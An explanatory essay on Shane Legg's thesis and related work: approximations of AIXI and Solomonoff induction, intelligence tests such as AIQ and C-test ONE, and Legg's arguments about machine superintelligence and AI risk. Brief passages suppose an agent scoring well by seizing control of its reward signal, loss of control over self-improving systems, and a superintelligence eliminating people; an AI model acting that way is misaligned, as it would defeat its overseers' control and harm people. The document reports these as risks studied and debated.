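*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that keeps AIXI's structure but replaces the two parts that are impossible to carry out. The agent averages over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than over all computable environments, and gives simpler models more weight. Context tree weighting lets it do this for a vast number of models at once. The agent also samples possible futures rather than examining all of them, and concentrates on the actions that look best so far.

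The agent started without the rules of any task. These are some of the tasks in which it came close to the best possible performance:

| Task | What the agent has to learn | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | The way to the cheese, though some squares look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
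| Tiger | To listen for the tiger before opening one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | To beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | When to bet in a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The agent matched or beat two other general-purpose learners on every task where a comparison was possible. Planning several steps ahead improved its results on a harder version of Tiger, in which it had to sit to listen and stand to open a door. Its average reward there was 3.97 per cycle, against −0.97 for a version with a simpler search.

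The largest test was a form of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

These results show that AIXI can guide the design of a working program, but also how far that program is from AIXI. The program needed half a million cycles to master tic-tac-toe, and the researchers chose how far it looked back and ahead separately for each task. They also had to make it explore at random, which AIXI doesn't need. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound, because these are hard to predict from a short window of recent bits.

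### Training networks to imitate Solomonoff induction

Neural networks offer a much broader class of models. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of random programs. The programs were in a language with seven instructions, and each ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The networks saw the output one symbol at a time and learned to predict the next.

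In theory, a network with the lowest possible average error must behave like a Bayesian mixture of the programs that produced its training data. If coin flips determine the programs, the mixture approaches Solomonoff's as the programs, data and network capacity increase without limit. Most random programs print nothing interesting, but Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that one can favour more promising programs without losing this guarantee. Doing so raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

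The largest networks performed practically as well as context tree weighting on data for which it is the best possible predictor. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones on the output of random programs. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, transferred a little of what they had learned to other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, which context tree weighting handles without difficulty. The theorem about the limit does not establish how close a real network gets to it.

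*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much a small gap between a trained predictor and the ideal mixture can increase prediction error. Let η be the predictor's average extra loss, in bits, relative to the mixture. Averaged over environments using the mixture's weights, the predictor's extra squared error is at most 0.69η. In a single environment μ, however, it can be as large as about η · 2^(K(μ)).

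Li and Teng's proof makes a predictor fail only after an improbable opening string, which barely raises its average loss. Suppose the ideal mixture gives some opening string a probability of one in a billion. If the predictor flips coins for the next million symbols after that string, its average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always starts with the string, all million predictions are worthless. A predictor can therefore score well on average and still fail completely on rare tasks. Li and Teng propose putting more of the important rare tasks into the training data.

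Their result is also consistent with Legg's. If η stayed finite over an endless sequence, the predictor's total error would be finite in every computable environment. No computable predictor can achieve this, because each one has a contrary sequence. For a real network, η can only measure the gap over sequences of limited length.

### Do large trained models bear Legg out?

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, consider large language models among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far, though the gap remains large and will never close completely. Their evidence includes compression, since a good predictor can be used to store data in less space. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compresses a set of images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for PNG, a format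 designed for images. Chinchilla also compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, but if the model itself counts as part of the compressed file, the total is 140 times the size of the original text.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to save space even when their own size is added to that of the compressed data. They report that models with up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors by this measure, but only on the kinds of data they were trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data appeared only in much larger models.

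Large models therefore fit Legg's picture, because the most general predictors are long programs and people found them by experiment. But Theorem 5.3.3 doesn't explain why they have to be so large. It shows that a general predictor must be complex, but a complex program need not be general, and large models aren't very general in Legg's sense. Consider a sequence with a single 1 after every million 0s. A short program that detects repetition will learn it. A transformer whose context holds only the last 100,000 symbols has only 0s in its context before each 1, so it will fail to predict any of the 1s unless it can store information elsewhere.

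The theorem's hard cases are also sequences that nobody could compute in practice, whereas language models learn from text, code and images. These models are more likely large because they have little time. Given unlimited time, a simple program could search for the pattern behind such data from scratch, but a large model has already stored many useful patterns. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) expresses the benefit in a formula for universal search, which tries possible solutions in order of how easy they are to describe. Finding a solution takes about 2^ℓ · T steps, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits and T is the time it takes to run. A system that has learned from earlier problems can describe familiar pieces of a solution more briefly, and every 20 bits it saves make the search about a million times faster.

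## Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score under the definition of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter defended the definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. In mathematics, an infinite sequence counts as random if it has no significant regularity, meaning that no program can compress it much. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a list of statistical tests, though a sequence that passes them all may still have a hidden pattern.

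Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strongest definition of randomness and look for better tests of it. If randomness were instead defined as passing the tests on the list, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes every test, and it would count as random.

The comparison is fair, except in how much the choice of reference machine matters. Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, which doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random but can change which of two agents has the higher universal intelligence. A practical test can therefore only approximate the score for the machine its designers chose.

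### Letter series from short programs

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built an intelligence test from program lengths in 1998. Their C-test (the C stands for comprehension) consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, give these examples:

| Series | Next letter | Complexity |
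|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | 12 |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward by two (a, c, e, g).

The complexity in the last column is Levin's Kt, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also charges for running time:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

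Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. Unlike K, Kt is computable. To check whether a series has a Kt of 12 or less, one runs every program of up to 12 bits for a limited time. A 5-bit program, for example, gets 2⁷ = 128 steps. No program runs indefinitely, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

The designers also rejected any series with two plausible continuations. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The rule "write the nth letter n times" continues it with c, but "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules have programs of similar length.

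People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. The designers planned to test machines as well, but in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could get reasonable scores on some IQ tests. A program specialised in letter series could presumably do the same on the C-test.

In Legg and Hutter's terms, a C-test series is an environment that gives no rewards and lets the agent act only after several observations. Universal intelligence extends the idea to environments that respond to every action, so an agent also has to explore and plan.

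### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn the interactive definition into a test for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues summarise several objections to using Υ directly. If a tester samples environments by the universal prior, very simple ones come up repeatedly. An environment with a one-bit program would appear in half of all draws. Another objection is that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is not clearly more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at everything.

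Many environments can't separate good agents from bad ones, for example because they always give the same reward. They do no harm in Legg and Hutter's infinite sum, but they waste time in a short test. Positive rewards are also a problem, because a higher total may mean only that the agent had more steps to collect them.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made these changes:

- Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages 0.
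- The score in an environment is the average reward, not the total.
- At every point, the agent's actions must still be able to affect its rewards.
- A computable measure of complexity replaces K.
- The test adjusts its difficulty to the examinee, so complex environments count for more than they do in Υ.
- Some versions also take the agent's speed into account.

The third change excludes traps such as Hutter's two unmarked doors. This makes the test fairer, but it leaves out a kind of irreversible mistake that is possible in the real world. Adaptive difficulty also means that two examinees may face quite different problems, so their scores are comparable only if the measure of complexity reflects how hard the problems are.

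### Twenty people against a simple learning program

Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues investigated this in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), using a simplified, non-adaptive version of the anytime test. They compared 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation.

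Each test had seven exercises, with between three and nine connected cells. Two objects called Good and Evil moved around the cells in a repeating pattern, and the player had to work out which was which. The player was rewarded for sharing a cell with Good and punished for sharing one with Evil. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had 350 moves in total, enough for about 20 minutes.

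Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when the pattern of movement was more complex, as measured by how far a compression program could shrink it. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people.

The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best, which gave the machine one advantage in the comparison. They concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and little that a person learned in one exercise was useful in the next. The researchers attributed these problems mainly to the universal distribution, which favours environments too simple for rich interaction.

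Legg and Veness instead suspect that the trial favoured algorithms because it used small worlds with random connections, not programs sampled from a universal language, and simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Either way, the result doesn't establish how people would score on Υ itself, though it does show that they have no automatic advantage when a test removes language, familiar objects and their other knowledge of the world.

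### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They published their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in 2011, when Legg was already at DeepMind. Its reference machine is BF, a programming language by Urban Müller. BF's eight instructions move a pointer left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, %, which writes a random symbol into the current cell.

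In each cycle, the agent's latest and earlier actions go on the input tape, and the environment's program runs. The first symbol it writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. The program `,..` reads an action and writes it as both the reward and the observation. With five symbols, the agent should always choose the highest-numbered action. The program `,%..` reads the action but replaces it with a random symbol, so no agent can do better than chance.

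To sample an environment, one draws random bits until they form a complete program. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling itself supplies the weights, and there is no need to know K. The score is then a plain average over N sampled programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

V̂(π, pᵢ) is the agent's measured reward in one trial with program pᵢ. An environment is more likely to appear if many programs describe it, whereas K depends only on the length of the shortest one.

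Because some programs never finish, Legg and Veness discarded any that exceeded 1,000 steps in a cycle, which left about 90%. They also removed pointless code, such as an addition immediately followed by a subtraction, and discarded programs that didn't both read and write. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of 0.

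Short samples give noisy scores, so Legg and Veness devoted much of their work to reducing the noise. Running each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, helped a little. Sorting the programs into groups, and sampling more from the groups where results varied most, made the test about four times as efficient. When comparing two agents, they gave both the same programs, so that neither could score higher by drawing an easier set.

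They tested six agents, here from lowest to highest score after 100,000 cycles per program:

1. Random chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores all observations.
3. Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps.
5. HLQ(λ) adds the self-adjusting learning rate from Legg's thesis.
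6. MC-AIXI is the working approximation of AIXI that Veness and colleagues had built.

Most researchers would have expected this order. The first five kept their order in shorter trials, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. A ranking by AIQ therefore depends on how much time the agents have. In Υ, by contrast, each environment determines when its rewards arrive.

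Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's resources in trials of 50,000 cycles. More planning consistently raised its score. Extending its memory beyond eight steps didn't seem to help, though the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

Legg and Veness acknowledged that an experiment can't prove a test of intelligence correct. Their main worry was the reference machine, because a language built around lists or logical rules would favour agents that are good at handling them. They were somewhat reassured that BF, the first language they tried, gave sensible results. The results also stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols and the order of reward and observation. But these were changes to one small language, so they provide little evidence of how a different one would rank the agents.

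Almost 40% of the environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five weren't very interesting. By 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

### Repeating the experiment

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, repeated the test with new samples of programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, reports how far each agent's best score differed from the original:

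| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents came within about a point of their old scores, and the order of the best scores didn't change. MC-AIXI's score differed more from its old one, probably because Legg and Veness hadn't published the agent's settings, which strongly affect its score. Over 840 combinations of settings, MC-AIXI averaged 47.5 after 100,000 cycles, but some groups of settings averaged 27 and others 52. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 40, while the rest averaged 49.

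In one result that contradicted the original, the agents' ranking changed when Vadinský changed the number of symbols, and with it the number of possible actions. More actions lowered every agent's score except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell the most. The agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. Even so, the finding weakens Legg and Veness's evidence that small changes to the machine don't matter.

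Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judges the test reliable but limited. It depends on the reference machine and on its settings, and the small differences between agents may mean that its environments are not complex enough. In a survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still considers AIQ the most suitable practical test available for artificial systems.

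### Human abilities as the yardstick

AIQ suits small programs that learn from scratch, but it is a poor fit for language models, partly because the test is so long. An agent tested on 10,000 programs for 100,000 cycles each has to make a billion decisions. At a tenth of a cent per decision, a single score would cost a million dollars. The environments also wouldn't draw on what a language model has learned about the world.

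Many recent tests start from human abilities instead. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) introduces an "AIQ Benchmark", which shares only its name with Legg and Veness's test. It imitates parts of the WAIS-IV, a version of Wechsler's IQ test for adults, including vocabulary, working memory and visual puzzles. Programs generate new questions, and the designers can raise the difficulty. Earlier models had scored at the top of existing verbal tests, so the 184 vocabulary questions focus on rare words.

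Using human tests to measure machines has practical advantages. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that IQ tests give stable results for people and predict academic performance, and the tests also cover abilities that people care about. A tester can also see where a model is weak, whereas Υ gives only a single number.

A high score is harder to interpret for a machine. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that IQ testers assume the test taker has human intelligence and estimate how much. The psychologist Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern test, couldn't observe intelligence directly, so he scored behaviour that tends to go with it. Vocabulary is useful evidence about children who grew up speaking the language of the test, but useless for those who grew up speaking another. In a model trained on an enormous amount of text, a large vocabulary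 may have little connection with the abilities that accompany it in people. Testers who measure machines by human abilities also give up Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for any possible agent.

### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper combines the two approaches. It revives the C-test under the name C-test ONE, with a language model as the reference machine and English descriptions as the programs. One of its series is H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. No short BF program could produce this series, but the phrase "chemical elements" is a short hint for a language model trained on text about chemistry.

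The difficulty of a series is the lowest score of any hint that lets the reference model continue it correctly. A hint's score adds a measure of how improbable the hint is under the model, given the series, to a measure of how long the model then takes to reason its way to the answer. Suppose the lowest-scoring hint has a probability of 1 in 1,024 (2⁻¹⁰), and the model writes 512 (2⁹) tokens, or pieces of words, to reach the answer. The difficulty is 10 + 9 = 19 bits.

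Because the reference model gets a hint, it can confirm answers that much stronger models fail to find on their own. Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics processor, certified 51 series this way. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities largely agreed with an index based on many other benchmarks.

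The table gives the difficulties, in bits, at which a model's fitted accuracy falls to two thirds and to one third. The last column uses another small model, Phi-4, as the reference machine.

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 to 190 | 125 to 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 to 182 | 128 to 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 to 165 | 130 to 174 |
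| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 to 105 | 59 to 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 to 94 | 71 to 125 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 to 11 | 7 to 9 |

The hardest series that Qwen3-14B certified has a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test could measure models well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, though it has few series that hard.

The old difficulty with reference machines appears here too, since the results depend on which model is the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol has a clear lead with Qwen3-14B, but the top three are practically level with Phi-4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is behind Claude Haiku 4.5 with one reference and ahead with the other. Some of this may be noise, since Phi-4 certified only 38 series, and not all of them were ones that Qwen3-14B certified.

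Hernández-Orallo accepts that the test favours the English language and Western culture, and suggests that other reference models could represent other cultures. This bias is partly an advantage when comparing language models, because it makes a problem's difficulty depend on knowledge that people and models share. But it also makes the test unsuitable for a dog, or for an agent like MC-AIXI that starts out knowing nothing. Like the original C-test, C-test ONE has no actions or rewards. As a next step, Hernández-Orallo proposes small interactive games whose difficulty is measured by how hard the solution is to find, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on how hard the game is to describe.

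## The thesis's case for taking machine superintelligence seriously

In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg turned from measuring very intelligent machines to asking whether anyone would ever build one. Most AI researchers avoided the subject in 2008. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, and funding agencies cut their support after a string of failures in the following decade. Legg didn't try to prove that superintelligence was coming. He wanted to show that nobody could completely rule it out, and he thought this was reason enough to prepare. His argument runs roughly like this:

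1. The human brain is a physical machine.
2. Other machines can be larger and faster than a brain and can run better algorithms, so the brain isn't the most intelligent machine possible.
3. People might build a more intelligent machine in several ways, and it isn't obvious that all of them will fail.
4. Such a machine would have an immense effect on humanity, good or bad.
5. Working out how to handle it will take a long time, so people who wait until it seems likely will start too late.
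6. Even a small probability of such a machine in the foreseeable future is therefore a reason to start work now.

### Why the brain isn't the limit

Some people reject the first step because they think humans have a special ingredient, such as a non-physical consciousness, that machines must lack. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on something beyond physics. People have often credited things to God or magic until science found precise laws for them. He concedes that nobody can rule out a special ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without one.

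For the second step, he compares the brain with the hardware of 2008:

| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 25 watts | 10 megawatts (a large supercomputer) | 400,000 |
| Width of a "wire" | 1 micrometre (an axon, or nerve fibre) | 45 nanometres | about 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 4 million |
| Signals per second | a few hundred at most | 4 billion | about 20 million |

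The table lists the machine's signal speed as the speed of light in a vacuum, but signals on a real chip are slower. Even at a hundredth of that speed, they would be 40,000 times as fast as signals in an axon.

Size was a less clear advantage for machines. Legg estimates that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on some 10¹⁴ connections between neurons that can each carry around 100 signals a second. The fastest computer of the time, IBM's Roadrunner, performed 10¹⁵. By these figures, a 10-megawatt machine as fast as Roadrunner would use 400,000 times as much power as a brain to do a tenth of the work. The cortex estimate is crude because it counts each signal at each connection as one operation. Legg reports that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the true figure was much higher, while some theoretical neuroscientists thought it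 could be lower.

Brains also use poor algorithms for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where a basic calculator beats any savant. Machines can copy knowledge from one another instead of having to be taught. They already carry more and fly higher than any animal, and Legg asks why human intelligence should be any different. He admits that designing a superintelligence could be beyond human ability, and that his argument shows only that one is possible.

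The second step looks stronger now than it did in 2008. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Machines can therefore do some intellectual work that had defeated the best human minds, though not yet all of it, since human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

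### Scaling down AIXI

Legg discusses three routes to an intelligent machine and says it's difficult to estimate the odds of any of them succeeding. The one closest to his thesis is to make AIXI practical. Besides AIXItl and his own learning rule, he lists several designs from the same tradition, such as Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. None came close to the power of the theory.

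Legg had proved that no program can predict every computable sequence. He recommended aiming for sequences that a program can generate with limited time and memory, but nobody knew how best to define that class. He suspected that someone might first discover an elegant algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequence, and that its successes and failures would then show which limits matter. He thought such a breakthrough was possible but saw no way to estimate its probability or to know whether existing computers could run the algorithm.

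### Simulating a brain

The second route was to copy the brain. No instrument could record when each neuron in a sizeable area fired and how the neurons were connected. The brain also has more than a hundred types of neuron. But Legg argued that a simulation only has to reproduce the basic parts and their connections accurately. Its builders need not understand how the brain as a whole works, and may build the simulation to find out.

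They could also leave out much of the brain. People without a cerebellum, one of the brain's largest parts, are still intellectually able. The neocortex matters most. It handles language, planning and the senses, and has nearly the same six-layered structure throughout. Legg took this as a sign that a single learning mechanism might do all these jobs. In people blind from birth, unused visual areas help with reading Braille by touch. In one experiment, researchers rewired a newborn ferret's brain so that the areas for sight and hearing received each other's input, and each area learned to process its new input.

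An IBM team had recently simulated a cortex about the size of a mouse's, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, at a seventh of real speed. Legg concluded that the gap between supercomputers and brains was perhaps smaller than some people thought. He expected the necessary hardware to take another ten years if his estimate of 10¹⁶ operations was 100 times too low.

He was about right on hardware. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. But nobody has produced human-level intelligence by simulating a cortex. Legg himself soon became more cautious. *Another prediction for human level AI* (2009) quotes a post in which he calls the workings of the cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and finds it hard to say how much real progress anyone had made.

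### Breeding intelligence, with Υ as the judge

The third route was artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate agents, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Natural evolution took billions of years on a whole planet, but Legg saw several shortcuts. Life spent about three of its four billion years reaching multicellular organisms, and programmers can skip that stage by giving agents a virtual body. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and intelligence only sometimes helps with that. Programmers could select for intelligence directly if they had a way to measure it.

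Legg proposed universal intelligence as the basis for that measure. Breeders would start with trivial pattern-recognition and interaction problems, which have the most weight in Υ, and slowly add more complex ones. They would keep checking that the agents could still solve the simple problems, so that the agents stayed general.

Evolution works best when a small improvement in an agent reliably raises its score, and Legg said that nobody knew how well Υ would do by this standard. Its weights suggest that breeders would rarely detect an improvement confined to one complex environment. If they drew environments at random according to those weights, a particular 30-bit environment would turn up about once in a billion draws. Legg's schedule of increasingly complex problems avoids this by testing agents on complex environments much more often than the weights imply, but the breeders are then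 no longer selecting for Υ itself.

Another problem is that strong selection fills the population with near-copies of the best agent, and progress stops. To preserve variety, Legg and Hutter had worked on methods that keep agents at many different levels of fitness. Legg also suggested starting from a rough model of the neocortex instead of from nothing. Even so, he thought a lack of computing power might be the biggest obstacle, and that decades of advancing technology might not be enough to overcome it. He suggested a possible solution, a worldwide network of volunteers' computers like the one already helping to search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

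A good measure of ability would not make the resulting agents safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's principal researcher, recalls persuading another would-be AGI builder that the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm was not enough. His point applies to Υ too, since an agent can score well by taking control of the reward signal.

None of Legg's three routes led to the strongest systems of 2026, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human-made data. He listed neural networks among a dozen techniques that might "suddenly advance in a dramatic way" with the right insight. Some researchers regard these networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction, which would bring them nearer to his first route, but their builders didn't arrive at them by scaling down AIXI. His third step still holds because it requires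 only that not every approach fail.

### Power and the intelligence explosion

For the fourth step, Legg relied on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Legg added that once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would soon build a much larger one.

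Legg and Good had in mind a single machine that keeps getting better. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) instead expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, with societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Their essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for writing on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 with Legg as managing editor.

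Legg also concluded from his definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, that a superintelligent machine would have something close to absolute power. This follows more easily from the informal definition than from the formula, because a high Υ score mostly reflects success in very simple environments. Legg thought Lord Acton was too pessimistic in writing that absolute power corrupts absolutely. In Legg's view power is neither good nor evil but "amplifies intention", which leaves open whose intention the machine would amplify. He therefore thought careful preparation might bring prosperity as well as avert disaster.

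Legg thought preparation should start early because ethics tends to lag behind technology, and people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. He described the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, as perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, and took comfort that well-known scientists had spoken at its 2007 conference. He also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

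The last step is the weakest part of the argument as Legg states it. "Nobody can rule it out" doesn't give a probability, and people can't prepare for every disaster they can't rule out. The conclusion also requires that early work would do some good, and Legg had doubts about whether the kind of work the Singularity Institute favoured would.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for AI that would remain safe for humanity however intelligent it became. In 2006 Legg sketched an argument on his blog that nobody could prove an AI to be friendly. The blogger Artir (2016), in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, says that the proof "wasn't solid" in the end. A reader of Artir's post understood the argument as follows:

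1. A proof that a machine is both powerful and friendly would also prove that it is powerful.
2. Limits like Gödel's prevent anyone from proving that a sufficiently powerful machine is powerful.
3. So nobody can prove that such a machine is both.

The reader replied that one could assume the machine is powerful and try to prove "if this machine is powerful, then it is safe". This answers the argument as he reconstructed it. He cited work by MIRI researchers on idealised agents that can read each other's programs, which provably cooperate with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. He also questioned whether safety needs a proof at all, since people have good reason to feel safe using laptops even though nobody has proved that a laptop won't burst into flames. Artir still saw a large gap between proofs about simple agents in simple games and a proof about a complete AGI.

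A proof of friendliness might not be worth much in any case. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a post from January 2013, points out that the proof could contain a mistake, and that any working system would have to differ from the perfect theory behind it. AIXI had so far led only to toy systems.

By 2009 Legg's objection had become practical. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post in which he describes the Singularity Institute as wanting one centrally coordinated project to produce a provably correct design. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail. He preferred an organisation that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious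 progress, everyone would focus on making its design as safe as possible.

This plan assumes that people will recognise early enough when to slow down, and will then be free to do so. In his thesis, Legg had warned against waiting until intelligent machines seemed imminent.

### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk titled "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes the final slide. Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

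- Desktop computers would commonly perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times as fast as the desktop machines. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Wood worried that an algorithm with almost human ability might suddenly become superintelligent when run on a supercomputer.

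Wood's readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One suspected that people could make AI friendly only after they understood AGI, which might be too late. Another expected a superintelligent machine to be kind, because very intelligent people usually are. A third referred the second to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips.

Supercomputers reached the speed Legg expected, and many groups set out to build AGI, though mostly without copying the brain's reward system. His prediction about safety has held up too. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay in September 2026 still named loss of control over future self-improving systems as a concern.

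### Legg's answers on risk in 2011

A year after Legg co-founded DeepMind, Alexander Kruel asked him and other researchers about AI risk for the online forum LessWrong (*Interview series on risks from AI*). Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Kruel asked Legg for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. Legg put the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. His answer applies only if AI is done badly, so it isn't a forecast of the overall chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

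Legg expected the people who built the first human-level machine to scale it up well beyond human level before it began improving itself. The process could be very fast, or extra computing power might add less and less intelligence.

Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in working out how to make AI provably safe before building it. He argued that people didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. One LessWrong reader objected that researchers could understand AGI without building it. They could study a range of designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. Another reader thought Legg was too worried about extinction, since a machine would have reasons to keep some humans, for instance to learn about the kinds of aliens it might meet.

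Legg thought awareness of the risks was too low. In May of the same year, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had likewise said in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". But Legg also feared that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could start an arms race.

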